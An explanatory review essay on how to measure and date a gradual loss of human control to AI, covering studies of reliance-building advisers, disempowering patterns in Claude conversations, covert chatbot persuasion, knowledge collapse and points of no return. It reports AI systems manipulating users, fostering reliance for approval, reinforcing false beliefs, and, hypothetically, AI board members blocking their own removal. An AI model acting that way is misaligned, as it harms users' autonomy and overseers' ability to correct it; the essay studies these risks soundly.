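An adviser trained to win approval may have a reason to send these messages. They are slightly less helpful, so they reduce approval at first, but a user who relies on the adviser second-guesses it less and approves more later. The adviser gains overall only if the relationship lasts long enough. With one set of numbers, the adviser's best strategy never includes building reliance in conversations of 15 rounds but does in conversations of 16, so a safety test that used only short conversations would miss the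 problem.

The index can completely miss a loss of control when the adviser is benevolent. Suppose the adviser always suggests studying Welsh. The woman studies on all ten evenings, and her index is zero. But she still follows its advice 30% of the time, so if the advice changed, she could count on studying on only seven evenings. Oberman calculates this guaranteed amount separately, and it is the better marker of when control was lost.

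The model also leaves out changes in what people want, the problem that makes culture so difficult, and Oberman defers them to future work. The woman wants to learn Welsh throughout, and only her behaviour changes. If the adviser had convinced her that Welsh was pointless, someone could still score her by her original values, but could not tell from the score whether she had been manipulated or had simply reconsidered. The model also assumes that her ability to study unaided never declines.

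### What 1.5 million conversations show

Sharma and colleagues looked for this kind of influence in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and the other two co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. To protect users' privacy, the team had AI models classify the conversations and summarise the patterns.

They looked for three kinds of harm: distorted beliefs, value judgements that aren't the user's own, and actions that don't fit the user's values. Transcripts seldom show a user's values, so they mostly measured the potential for harm. In a typical severe case of distorted belief, Claude agreed with a user's suspicion that relatives or intelligence agencies were stalking them. In other conversations, users asked Claude to judge a partner's character and accepted its judgement, or sent romantic messages exactly as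 Claude had written them.

| | Severe potential | Moderate or severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 0.076% | At least about 0.5% | 0.048% |
| Borrowed value judgements | 0.01% to 0.076% | At least about 0.5% | None found |
| Actions against own values | 0.01% to 0.076% | At least about 0.9% | 0.018% |

The middle column is the number of conversations that the researchers summarised in detail divided by 1.5 million, so it is only a rough minimum. The rates also vary by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the harms, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Severe cases are rare, but at 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.076% would mean 76,000 cases a day.

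The trend comes from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, especially from about June 2025, but stayed below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards those subjects can't fully explain the rise. Sharma and colleagues don't know the cause. New models came out around that time, but the kind of person who rates conversations may also have changed.

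The ratings also support the case against using approval as a test. Users rated conversations with disempowering potential more favourably than average, even when they had visibly adopted a false belief. Ratings fell below average when users had acted against their values, often because they regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". Regret is therefore a useful sign that someone has acted out of character, but a poor way to detect a changed belief, since most users who adopted false beliefs kept them.

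The study covers one company's chatbot and looks at each conversation in isolation, so it would miss a user who followed some advice, regretted it and never returned to report it. It was also designed to find striking cases. If Claude nudged every user slightly towards the same opinion, hardly any conversation would look disempowering, but the combined effect on a culture could be much larger.

### How much of culture AI writes

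Kulveit and colleagues propose society-wide cultural metrics that would track the share of widely consumed content created mainly by people, how common and deep relationships between people and AI are, and changes in how culture passes between people. They also propose testing whether leading models can move people emotionally, write persuasively or create new ideologies.

The best figures so far are on AI-generated content. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They estimate that in August 2026 about 24% of pages contained text that AI had written or edited, up from almost none before 2022. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

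AI detectors make mistakes, so Visokay and colleagues used pages from before ChatGPT to estimate how often theirs wrongly flagged human writing, and corrected for it. This correction works much better for an average over many texts than for a single text. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI.

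The 24% probably overstates AI's share of what people read. The figure was 11.6% on the sites that other important sites link to most, and 27.5% on the least connected sites, which include a dog-walking service in Louisville and a Swedish rabbit breeder. Visokay and colleagues also cite an audit of American newspapers from summer 2025 that found AI use in roughly 9% of articles, mostly in small local outlets.

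The figure also doesn't show who decided what to write. If the rabbit breeder asks AI to tidy her grammar, her page counts the same as one that AI wrote entirely, though the opinions in it are still her own. But a count of web pages misses everything people read inside a chatbot, where AI may influence them much more.

### Whether AI changes people's minds

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested how much influence a chatbot has in ordinary use. The researchers built a chatbot and recruited registered voters from three American states to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each person's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary version.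 At the end, one of these two groups had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds about basic income.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. In a hypothetical referendum on a monthly payment of $1,500, the hidden persuasion would shift the vote by one percentage point, which could easily be chance, and the open conversation would shift it by 21 points.

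The hidden arguments had little effect partly because people seldom encountered them. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform, 40% of the group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. But people whose habits gave the chatbot more openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as people whose habits gave it the fewest, yet they were no more persuaded. The group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and was less keen to keep using it.

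This is strong evidence against the fear that a company could easily steer millions of people by secretly changing its chatbot's instructions, at least on one issue over two months. It is much weaker evidence about gradual disempowerment, because the comparison groups also used a chatbot for those eight weeks. If ordinary chatbots influence everyone who uses them, all the groups would have changed together, and the experiment could not have detected it. To measure that influence, researchers would need a group that used no chatbot.

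People can also invite this influence. In the conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, users who received moral verdicts had nearly always asked for them. Chatbots have fewer opportunities to influence people's political views. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for a week in September 2026, when about 5.75% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, policy or social issues and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation.

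Open persuasion can affect what people do as well as what they think. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with AI had sizeable effects on political behaviour. Open persuasion can also leave people better informed. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which talking to AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 standard deviations on average. If a chatbot talks someone out of a conspiracy theory, AI has shaped their beliefs, but they probably have more control over their life than before. A marker that treated every change of mind as lost control would count this gain as a loss. A more informative test would be whether the person can now explain, without the chatbot, why the theory is false.

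### When people stop learning for one another

AI could also weaken a culture without persuading anyone. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) describes a mathematical model in which good advice from AI gradually destroys the knowledge people share.

A programmer who spends a day tracing a rare bug to fix her own system also learns something general that she can post online for strangers. If an AI system fixes the bug in a minute, she is better off, but the strangers get nothing. Neither she nor anyone else has a reason to take their loss into account.

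In the model, people need both shared knowledge and advice that fits their own situation, and neither their own effort nor AI advice is much use without the shared part. Shared knowledge also goes out of date as the world changes. In slightly simplified notation, it develops like this:

1 ÷ *K*(next) = 1 ÷ (*K* + *L*) + *D*

*K* is the precision of shared knowledge, *L* is what people's learning adds to it in each period, and *D* is how much the world changes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that *K* is 4, *L* is 1 and *D* is 0.05. The right-hand side is 0.25, so *K* stays at 4 and learning just keeps up with change. If AI advice halves *L* to 0.5, *K* falls to about 3.67. People then have less shared knowledge to build on, so they get less out of learning and *L* falls again.

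The outcome depends on how sharply people cut their effort. If they respond only moderately, shared knowledge settles at a lower level. If they respond very strongly, so that a 1% drop in the reward for learning cuts effort by more than 4%, the model has a tipping point. Society recovers if its stock of shared knowledge is above a certain level, but otherwise that stock falls to zero. More accurate AI raises the level needed for recovery, and beyond a certain accuracy no stock is enough.

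A decline in shared knowledge would be hard to detect, because better advice can improve each person's decisions even as that knowledge shrinks. A hospital might report fewer mistakes every year while its doctors contributed less to medicine. Researchers would have to measure shared knowledge directly, for example by counting how many new problems people solve and explain in public.

Acemoglu and colleagues present a theoretical model rather than measurements, and nobody knows whether people's actual effort is sensitive enough to produce a tipping point. They cite studies showing falling activity on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, and on the parts of Wikipedia that ChatGPT replaces most easily. Those declines fit the model, though some of the questions people stopped asking on Stack Overflow may have already been answered there many times.

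The most doubtful assumption in the basic model is that AI adds no general knowledge of its own, but AI has already helped scientists design new proteins. In a version where AI generates some knowledge but can't fully replace human learning, general knowledge still declines, though not to zero. That would be better for welfare but not necessarily for control, since people might come to depend on AI for knowledge that few of them could check.

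### Whether AI differs from earlier media

New media have always changed cultures. Printing helped to split the western Church, and television changed what people bought, wore and laughed at. Older people often disliked the results, but few historians would say that humanity lost control of its culture to the printing press. One could argue that a world in which AI writes half of all web pages has likewise adopted a new tool, which doesn't prove that people have lost influence over their culture. The experiment by Velez and colleagues supports this argument, since its participants used a biased chatbot for eight weeks and barely changed their minds.

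Kulveit and colleagues reply that every earlier medium still needed people. Printing presses copied books, but people wrote them, chose which ones to pass on and lived by the ideas in them. This set a rough limit on how harmful an idea could become, because an idea that ruined the communities that held it tended to die out with them. AI is the first technology that could take over all of these roles, including that of audience.

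The difference they point to in their reply is real, but it lies mostly in the future. In 2026 most writers still care mainly about human readers. An early exception is "Sydney", an erratic and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and those texts became training data for later models. Kulveit and colleagues report that a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. The harm was small, and people did much of the work of spreading the pattern, but it lasted partly because machines reproduced it easily.

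One marker that follows from this argument is whether a song, a belief or a way of speaking would die out if people lost interest in it. As long as that is true of nearly everything in a culture, people keep a kind of veto over the culture, however much of it AI writes. They would lose that veto as AI systems increasingly wrote for one another and chose what to pass on.

Thriving human art would not settle whether people had lost control, because human culture could flourish beside a much larger culture that people don't steer. Kulveit and colleagues point to Indigenous cultures in North America, some of which are in some ways more vibrant than ever, with new tools and wider audiences, but remain marginal in the countries around them. Survival alone is also weak evidence of control, since Latin stayed in use long after the western Roman emperors were gone.

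Whichever test researchers choose, they need a record of what people valued and how well they reasoned before relying on AI. Most adults in 2026 grew up without chatbots, so researchers can still collect much of that record by asking them.

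## Combining the markers into a rule for setting a date

Measuring human influence over institutions, the economy, armed force and culture gives four results, but people will want one date. The four markers probably won't cross their thresholds in the same year, so the choice of rule for combining them can move the date by more than a decade, even among people who accept the same figures.

### Four rules applied to the same figures

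The numbers in this example are invented to illustrate the choice. Human influence starts at 100 on each marker. Each year it falls by 2 points on the institutional marker, 5 on the economic, 2.5 on the military and 4 on the cultural. The threshold is 50. A marker that falls steadily reaches its threshold after:

years = (100 − threshold) ÷ yearly fall

The economic marker therefore takes 10 years, the cultural marker 12.5, the military marker 20 and the institutional marker 25.

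An analyst could declare control lost when any one marker reaches the threshold, when a majority (three of the four) have reached it, when all four have, or when their average does. The table gives the year for each rule, with thresholds of 60 and 40 for comparison.

| Rule | Threshold 60 | Threshold 50 | Threshold 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any marker | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| Plain average | About 12 | About 15 | About 18 |
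| Majority | 16 | 20 | 24 |
| All markers | 20 | 25 | 30 |

The choice of rule affects the date more than the choice of threshold here. Replacing "any" with "all" makes the date 15 years later at a threshold of 50, while moving the threshold by ten points never shifts a date by more than five years.

The "any" rule sets the date at year 10, when people still have a lot of influence. The institutional marker is at 80 and the military marker at 75, so voters and soldiers could object that they have lost fairly little. The "all" rule sets the date too late, at year 25, when people have had no economic influence for five years and their cultural influence has just reached zero.

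The average avoids both extremes but needs a stronger assumption, that a point on one marker is worth the same as a point on another. Nobody knows how many points of influence over culture equal one point of influence over the army. *The Global State of Democracy Indices Methodology* (Skaaning and Hudson, 2026) explains that if a scale only ranks things, and the distances between its scores are unknown, an average means little unless we make demanding assumptions. The other three rules avoid this problem because they compare each marker only with its own threshold.

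The date also depends on how the markers are weighted. If the economic and cultural markers count for 40% each and the other two for 10% each, the average reaches 50 in about year 12. If the institutional and military markers get the 40% weights instead, the average does not reach 50 until about year 19. An analyst who chose the weights after seeing the data could get almost any date in between, so it is better to publish the weights beforehand.

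### Whether one system can rescue the rest

Skaaning and Hudson, who built country indices for the intergovernmental organisation International IDEA, suggest asking whether a low score on one part of a concept lowers the others, and whether a high score on one part can make up for a low score on another, before combining the parts.

In their index of political representation, Skaaning and Hudson multiply a score for how freely parties compete by a score for how many adults may vote, because representative government needs both. A country where parties compete freely (0.9) but very few adults can vote (0.1) scores 0.09, while averaging would give it 0.5.

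An average of the four markers could hide a fatal loss in one of them. Scores of 80, 80, 80 and 0 average 60, which is well above the threshold. But if the zero is for armed force, whoever directs the weapons could take away what the other three markers measure.

The "any" rule is right if people need all four kinds of influence to stay in control. The "all" rule is right if any surviving kind would be enough to restore the rest. An average fits cases in between, where strong influence in one system partly makes up for weak influence in another.

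Rescue has some historical precedent. The British parliament limited factory hours for children in 1833 and for women and teenagers in 1847, when most factory workers had little bargaining power and no vote. But the factories still needed those workers, and politicians had reason to fear unrest. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people whose work nobody needed could count on similar help.

Decline in one system might also speed decline in the others. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that human influence over the economy, politics and culture would decay at the same time, partly because governments keep turning to visible emergencies while the slow loss continues. Its scenario is set around 2049, so nobody can check it yet. In the worked example, if every marker fell by 5 points a year once the economic marker had reached 50, the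 last would reach the threshold in year 16 instead of year 25. The gap between the "any" and "all" dates would shrink from 15 years to six, so the choice of rule would matter much less.

The military marker has the strongest case for separate treatment, because losing control of force endangers the other three markers, but keeping it doesn't protect them. A rule could therefore declare control lost when the military marker reaches its threshold, or when the other three all do. In the example, this gives year 20, the same as a majority rule. If the military marker instead fell by 10 points a year, this rule would give year 5 and a majority rule would give year 12.5.

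The best evidence that one system can rescue another is a recent case of it doing so. For example, a low economic score would be much less alarming if a new law had recently raised households' share of the economy after a sharp fall. Governments can also check for this ability before a crisis. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, and keep the expertise they would need to do it. A low score by itself describes only current conditions, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out, so it can't show that a loss is permanent.

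#### When the markers are unreliable

A majority rule is hard to justify by how power works, since no law of politics makes three the important number. It is more useful as protection against bad measurements. If each marker has a 10% chance of wrongly showing a loss in a given year, and the errors are independent, the chance of a false alarm is:

- about 34% if any marker is enough
- about 0.4% if it takes at least three
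- 0.01% if it takes all four.

The drawback of the "all" rule is that it is more likely to miss a real loss of control. If people have lost all four kinds of influence, and each marker has a 10% chance of missing it, the rule will miss the loss about 34% of the time. These figures are too optimistic if the markers share a source of error, such as a single ministry that supplies all the data.

Skaaning and Hudson distinguish two kinds of indicator, which helps to decide when a majority rule makes sense. Some indicators reflect a single underlying condition, as infant mortality and life expectancy both reflect basic welfare, so researchers can drop one without changing what they are measuring. Other indicators make up the concept, and leaving one out changes its meaning. Several measures of whether officials check AI advice probably belong to the first kind, so a majority or an average of them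 is reasonable. The four criteria look more like the second kind, because somebody who ignores force is asking a different question.

### Why an interval may be more accurate than a day

It is light at noon and dark at midnight, but there is no exact second when it becomes dark. More precise measurements wouldn't settle it, because "dark" is a vague word, and people who know exactly how much light there is can still disagree about whether to call it dark.

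Loss of control is probably vague in the same way. In the worked example, people are in control under all four rules before year 10 and under none of them from year 25. In between, the answer depends on the rule. An analyst could therefore report that control was lost "between year 10 and year 25", which is less satisfying than a single year but better supported by the figures. If the thresholds can be anywhere from 40 to 60, the interval widens to between year 8 and year 30.

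The philosopher Timothy Williamson has argued that vague words have sharp boundaries but that people can't know where they are. If he is right, there is one true date, but nobody could find it, so an honest report would still give an interval.

The ends of the interval are also a little arbitrary, since year 9 is hardly different from year 10. Astronomers handle the same problem with twilight by dividing it into three stages, with cut-offs when the sun is 6, 12 and 18 degrees below the horizon. The 12-degree cut-off matters to sailors because beyond it they can no longer see the horizon well enough to navigate by the stars. A graded scale of human control could work like this, with each cut-off tied to something people can no longer do, such as reverse a decision within a year.

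Some purposes need a single date. A treaty, for example, needs a definite date to come into force, and a range such as 2040 to 2055 would not be enough. The parties could agree on a date by convention, as countries do with the age of adulthood, provided nobody later treated it as a finding about when control was lost.

### How researchers date democratic decline

Democracy researchers already track a gradual loss of political control in many countries. Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project at the University of Gothenburg, collects scores from more than 4,200 experts. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes the project's rule for finding a decline. Researchers look for yearly drops of more than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the drops add up to more than 0.1 within several years, the researchers record a decline and back-date its start to the year it began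 in earnest. They treat anything smaller as fluctuation.

Applied to the average in the worked example, a rule like this would confirm a decline in year 3, after a total fall of just over 10 points, and date its start to the first year. It would separate three dates that people easily confuse: when a decline began, when researchers could confirm it, and when it crossed a threshold. It would not show when control was lost.

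The project also identifies cases that are too close to call. Nord and colleagues count 87 democracies at the end of 2025, but 13 of them might be autocracies and 8 of the autocracies might be democracies, so the number of democracies could be anywhere from 74 to 95. International IDEA instead publishes separate scores for representation, rights, the rule of law and participation, and declines to merge them into a single "mash-up" index. It labels scores above 0.7 as high and below 0.4 as low, but Skaaning and Hudson warn that these cut-offs can separate countries that are very similar.

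Different cut-offs can put the same country in different categories. In 2026 Freedom House, an American research organisation, kept the United States in its "free" category, while V-Dem moved it from liberal democracy to electoral democracy, according to The New Republic's *A Shocking Third Report Gives U.S. Democracy Another Terrible Score*. Both reports were negative, so they disagreed less than their labels did. Nord and colleagues also mark the United States as a borderline case that could still belong in the higher category. Experts assess elections only in election years. V-Dem notes that the country's 2025 election scores therefore describe 2024, which limited how far its overall democracy score could fall. An index of human control would have the same weakness if some of its markers were years older than others.

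The date also depends on how countries are weighted. Nord and colleagues estimate that by 2025 the world's average level of democracy had fallen back to its 1995 level if every country counts equally, its 1989 level if countries are weighted by land area, and its 1978 level if they are weighted by population. Weighted by the size of economies, it was the lowest in over 50 years. Nord and colleagues prefer to weight by population because democracy means rule by the people. The same reasoning would favour weighting by population when dating humanity's loss of control, since otherwise a few small countries that kept control could hide its loss among billions of people.

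#### The dispute over expert judgement

Researchers disagree about how much of the recent decline in democracy is real. Little and Meng, in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), looked at facts that need little judgement, such as whether ruling parties lose elections, and found little sign of a worldwide decline over the previous decade. Governments were losing elections about as often as in the late 1990s, and leaders weren't evading term limits more often. More journalists were in jail, but fewer were being killed.

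Little and Meng offer two explanations for the gap between these facts and the experts' scores. Experts may have become gloomier as news about failing democracies increased, or leaders may have switched to subtler methods that simple facts don't capture. V-Dem's statistical model corrects for experts who are harsher than others, but it assumes that each expert's standards stay the same over time.

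Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025), in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, tested the first explanation on 334 of the project's own experts. They asked a random half about the state of democracy worldwide before asking about the country each expert knew best. If pessimism about the world lowers experts' ratings of individual countries, that half should have given lower ratings. The early question did make them more pessimistic about local restaurants. But on a scale from 0 to 1, they rated the trend in the country they knew best at 0.31, compared with 0.35 in the other half, a difference small enough to be chance.

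This is good evidence that a passing reminder doesn't distort expert judgement much, but weaker evidence about years of bad news, which could have affected both halves equally. In its guide to such measures, the research network Democratic Erosion (2025) recommends weighing the strengths of subjective and objective ones, since subjective measures are more open to bias and objective measures can miss what is hard to count. Tracking gradual disempowerment would require both. Elections could go on changing governments after AI systems had taken over most of what governments do, so Little and Meng's best indicator might not change at all.

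### How economists date recessions

In the United States, a committee at the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private organisation, decides when recessions began and ended. Its basic problem is that different indicators turn at different times, as Robert Hall, who chaired the committee for its first 46 years, describes in *The business cycle dating process*.

NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* defines a recession as a significant fall in economic activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. NBER's dating committee uses six monthly series, including employment, industrial production and consumer spending, with no fixed weights. A downturn has to meet the tests of depth, spread and duration to some degree, but an extreme result on one can partly offset a weak result on another. The 2020 downturn lasted only two months but counted as a recession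 because it was so deep and widespread.

Someone dating a loss of control could copy this by requiring every marker to fall to 70 or below and the average to fall to 50. In the worked example this gives year 15, about the same as the plain average. The extra condition would matter if people had lost nearly all their economic and cultural influence but hardly any of the rest. Scores of 90, 90, 0 and 10 average 47.5, so the plain average would count control as lost, but the stricter rule would not because two markers are still above 70.

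Judgement has advantages over a simple formula. Newspapers often define a recession as two consecutive quarters of falling GDP, a rule that would have missed the recession of 2001. But standards can drift without a written formula. Romer and Romer (2019), in *NBER Business Cycle Dating*, show that the criteria have changed repeatedly since the 1920s. Researchers set the oldest dates partly from indexes that measured activity relative to its trend, which tends to make recessions start earlier and end later. Romer and Romer, both members of the committee, think the old dates need either major revision or a separate list. They also want statistical methods to play a larger part, without replacing judgement.

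The committee deliberately waits for revised data and for any doubt to pass, and since 1978 it has never had to change an announced date. For the six recessions since 1980, it took an average of about seven months to announce the start and 15 to announce the end. When it announced in June 2020 that a recession had begun, the recession had already ended in April. Such a delay hardly matters to a historian, but it would matter a great deal to anyone hoping to act on the announcement.

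Recessions are also easier to date because they keep happening. The committee can compare each downturn with earlier ones, and the recovery shows when the decline ended. Humanity might lose control only once and never regain it, which would leave no earlier cases for setting the markers' weights and no recovery to show when the decline ended.

### The AI Power Disparity Index

*The AI Power Disparity Index* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2025) proposes an index of who has power over whom in AI. It starts with four groups: academia, civil society (the public and its organisations), the technology sector and government. For each pair, the index would describe one group's power over the other in six parts, mostly taken from the political scientist Robert Dahl.

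To illustrate the parts, suppose a government wants to stop a company from releasing a risky model. The *base* of the government's power is its legal authority, and its *means* is the threat of a fine. The *scope* is the behaviour it can affect, here the release. The *degree* is how much the threat changes the probability of release. If the threat reduces that probability from 90% to 30%, the degree is 60 percentage points. The last two parts are the cost to the government of making the threat and the cost to the company of complying.

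Kim and colleagues doubt that a single number could describe a group's total power, because the components of that power may not be comparable. They would instead publish a profile of each group, a set of scores for each pair and a written report. To choose the indicators, they recommend the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously in several rounds and see a summary of the others' views after each round. Anonymity should prevent experts at large technology companies from dominating the discussion.

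The index is so far only a design, with no scores, and it would answer only part of the question. A steady rise in the technology sector's power over civil society would be useful evidence that most people were losing control. But the index defines power as a relation "among human actors", so it can't measure power held by AI systems themselves. If AI systems came to make nearly all the decisions in both ministries and technology companies, the two groups might look well balanced while people had little influence in either. Adding AI systems as a fifth group would help, though researchers would then have to distinguish what a system does for its owner from what it does instead of its owner.

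### How a careful rule can still give a wrong date

#### Counting AI use as lost control

Two software companies that let AI write all their code would score the same on any measure of AI use, even if they differ in how much control their staff have over the software. At the first, the staff can say what the product should do differently and have the change working by the evening. At the second, nobody knows why the billing system charges some customers twice, and the staff are afraid to touch it.

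*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, an online post, makes this objection to many proposed metrics. It suggests interviewing the people who use the AI and checking whether they can predict what a system will do. An artist who can get the picture she had in mind has more control than one who picks the best of twenty images she couldn't predict. Having more options isn't enough to give someone control. In the post's example, a remote control for the whole universe wouldn't empower someone who didn't know what the buttons did.

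*Tracking AI Influence*, a website that collects indicators of AI's growing influence over society, helps show where to look. But AI's influence can grow without people's influence shrinking. *Memetic Capture* (2026) proposes an index of human influence over culture, with parts for production, selection, social participation and diversity. Its production score falls as AI makes more of the output. If a small theatre used AI to translate its play into five languages, that score would fall even though more people would be seeing a play written by people.

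#### Gaming the measures

Once a measure has consequences, people have a reason to improve the number instead of what it measures. The selection score in *Memetic Capture* counts human oversight as meaningful only if people can override the algorithm and do so more often than a set minimum. A video platform could meet that minimum by paying someone to swap the ninth and tenth recommendations on a few thousand lists a day. A government could hold votes on trivial matters to make its parliament look busy.

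Auditors could make this harder by choosing tests at random from a long list each year and revealing the choice only afterwards, much as schools do with exam questions. This would make results from different years harder to compare, so auditors would need to repeat a few tests every year.

#### Moving the threshold

A loss of control may also go unnoticed if the scoring standard shifts. A score that compared each country with that year's best would always give the best country full marks, even if its people had lost half their influence since 2026. International IDEA largely avoids this by comparing each country with the best and worst results since 1975. Human raters' standards are harder to keep fixed, because people may get used to having less control. Researchers could check for this by having raters score the same few fictional cases every year, such as a town whose council approves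 every budget its AI system proposes. If the town's score rose from 30 in 2027 to 55 in 2040, the raters' standards would have changed.

A measure of change can mislead even when standards stay fixed. Nord and colleagues report that the number of countries becoming more autocratic fell from a record 50 in 2021 to 44 in 2025, but they caution against taking this as good news, because some countries, including Russia and Türkiye, left the count only after they had become autocracies. An index that tracked only yearly losses of human influence would likewise improve once people had no influence left to lose.

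## Setting the date early enough to act

A rule for dating the loss of control can be accurate but useless as a warning. People who want to prevent the loss need to know how long they can wait to act, which depends as much on how fast they can respond as on how much influence they have left.

### Three dates for the same loss

Suppose the people of one valley are the last speakers of a language. In 1960, parents there start raising their children in the national language. By 1990, the youngest fluent speakers are too old to have children. The last speaker dies in 2030. The loss is then complete, and most people recognise it, but no family has been able to pass the language on in the ordinary way since 1990.

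A loss of control to AI could have three dates: when people can no longer reverse it, when it is complete, and when they recognise it. People may recognise it a generation late, as they did with the fall of the Western Roman Empire in 476.

In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes*, Kokotajlo argues that the point of no return is the date that matters for planning. He starts with career advice for someone who expects an AI takeover in fifteen years and is considering a long degree. The degree won't help if, by the time they finish, nobody can do much to change the outcome. They should ask when people like them will lose the ability to reduce the risk, which could be years before AI systems openly hold power.

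One of Kokotajlo's examples is close to gradual disempowerment. Fairly weak AI systems spread through the economy, and their abilities improve faster than the methods for keeping them safe. The systems make so much money that political opposition defeats any attempt to slow them down or keep them out of positions of power. In another example, AI tools for persuasion have made politics so tribal that nobody can get governments to take the danger seriously. In both cases, it is already too late to stop the AI systems, although they don't yet run the world. Kokotajlo quotes the philosopher Toby Ord making the same point about climate change, whose damage can arrive long after the last chance to prevent it.

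This is a good argument for anyone whose plans take years to have an effect. A government that needs ten years to train inspectors gains little from a warning that comes five years ahead. But a point of no return is much harder to observe than a takeover. Kokotajlo also accepts that influence might disappear gradually over several years, and that this may have already begun.

### The falling ball and the net

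One reader replied to Kokotajlo that a point of no return exists only relative to a set of interventions, and gave the example of a ball dropped from a great height. The ball gains about 9.8 metres per second of speed every second. A net that can stop it at up to 19.6 metres per second will work for the first two seconds, and one that can stop it at 29.4 will work for three. Nobody can say when it became too late to catch the ball without knowing which net they have, so it would be a mistake to work out the date first and then use it to decide how strong a net to buy.

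The reader also doubted that something as complicated as real influence would ever run out on an identifiable day. A pessimist could say that most of the good chances had already passed, some when OpenAI was founded and others in 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener didn't set aside his other work to focus on the problem.

Kokotajlo agreed with most of this but thought the post had already allowed for it, because it defined the date relative to a "we", a group of people with some influence now. He measures the loss from the influence that group has today, so chances missed in 1960 don't count, and the point of no return comes when most of the remaining influence is gone.

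That answer works for planning, since nobody can act in the past, but it works less well for keeping a record. If people in 2045 had a tenth of the influence people have now, and measured from 2045, they would still place the point of no return in the future. Their children could do the same with a tenth of that influence. Anyone who publishes a date should specify the starting year as well as the group and its means.

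The objection is also mildly encouraging, because people can sometimes improve their means of recovery. Hebrew returned to everyday speech after many centuries in which hardly anyone spoke it at home, partly because people had never stopped reading and writing it. Someone who recorded the valley's last speakers and wrote a grammar would move that language's point of no return well past 1990.

### What makes a loss irreversible

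A single institution could face all three obstacles Boudreaux named in RAND's interview: lost skills, the disruption of removing AI systems, and the need for their consent. Suppose a city lets AI run its port. Ten years later, none of the staff has ever scheduled a ship by hand. The cranes, the customs office and the railway all take their bookings from the same system, so removing it would close the port for months. AI systems also hold three of the five seats on the port's board, so the board can't vote to remove them unless at least one of them agrees.

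The city could hire retired harbour masters and cover the losses from a few bad months. It couldn't buy the missing vote, but it might not need that vote if the developers had trained the AI systems to hand back power whenever people asked. Whether the third obstacle is serious therefore depends on how the systems behave, while the other two would exist even if the systems were perfectly obedient.

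The loss of skills may be the obstacle that grows least noticeably. In *The enrichment paradox*, Park, Kim and Han (2026) model how people's ability changes as they delegate more to AI. They assume that people forget what they don't use, and that learning takes both practice and some existing ability. The need for existing ability makes recovery hard. A slightly rusty pilot can get better by flying, but one who has forgotten how to land can't safely practise landing. Park and colleagues calibrated the model to education, medicine, navigation and aviation, and found a critical threshold for the loss of ability. Those fields mostly involve skills that one person can have, so the result is only suggestive about institutions such as a parliament or a central bank.

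#### Sahoo's threshold for institutions

Subramanyam Sahoo's *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* looks for a similar threshold in institutional capacity, meaning how well people in an institution can challenge and change what AI systems recommend. This capacity declines as governments keep moving money and experts from long-term work to the latest visible crisis. Below the threshold, rebuilding capacity would take so much money for so long that no institution would choose to do it, even if politicians wanted it to.

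The main equation is:

next year's capacity = this year's capacity × (1 − *δ* × *D* − *α*)

*D* is the share of decisions that people delegate to AI. Sahoo sets *δ*, how fast delegation erodes capacity, at 0.08. The last term, *α*, is 0.09 but applies only when people leave their capacity unused. An institution that delegated everything and stopped practising would lose 17% of its capacity every year.

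With these values, Sahoo finds that institutions reach the threshold in 15 to 20 years. The range widens to 8 to 50 years if erosion is faster or slower. Common safeguards, such as public registers in which people can contest AI decisions, delay the threshold but don't stop institutions from reaching it. Sahoo thinks such registers could make things worse by making decisions look accountable when challenges almost never succeed. Protecting the budgets for long-term work, so that crises can't drain them, delays the threshold to about year 38.

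None of these dates is strong evidence, because the paper doesn't specify how much capacity is left at the threshold. After 15 years, an institution would have about 6% of its capacity left if it delegated everything and stopped practising, but 54% if it delegated half its decisions and kept practising. The main equation also has no term for training or recruitment, so capacity can fall or stay level but can't rise, which makes the decline closer to an assumption than a finding.

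Sahoo tests the idea against the US federal budget, in which spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, adjusted for inflation. The spending didn't recover when the economy did, which fits the claim that institutions don't rebuild capacity on their own. But almost all of the decline happened before government used AI much, and a budget is only a rough guide to what officials can do. The paper also puts prevention at about 86% of all federal spending in 2007, which can't be right, since the government spent about $2.7 trillion that year.

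The general idea may still be correct. Sahoo expects the threshold to change with how fast AI advances and how deeply people delegate to it, so a government couldn't measure it once and rely on the result.

### How early the alarm has to sound

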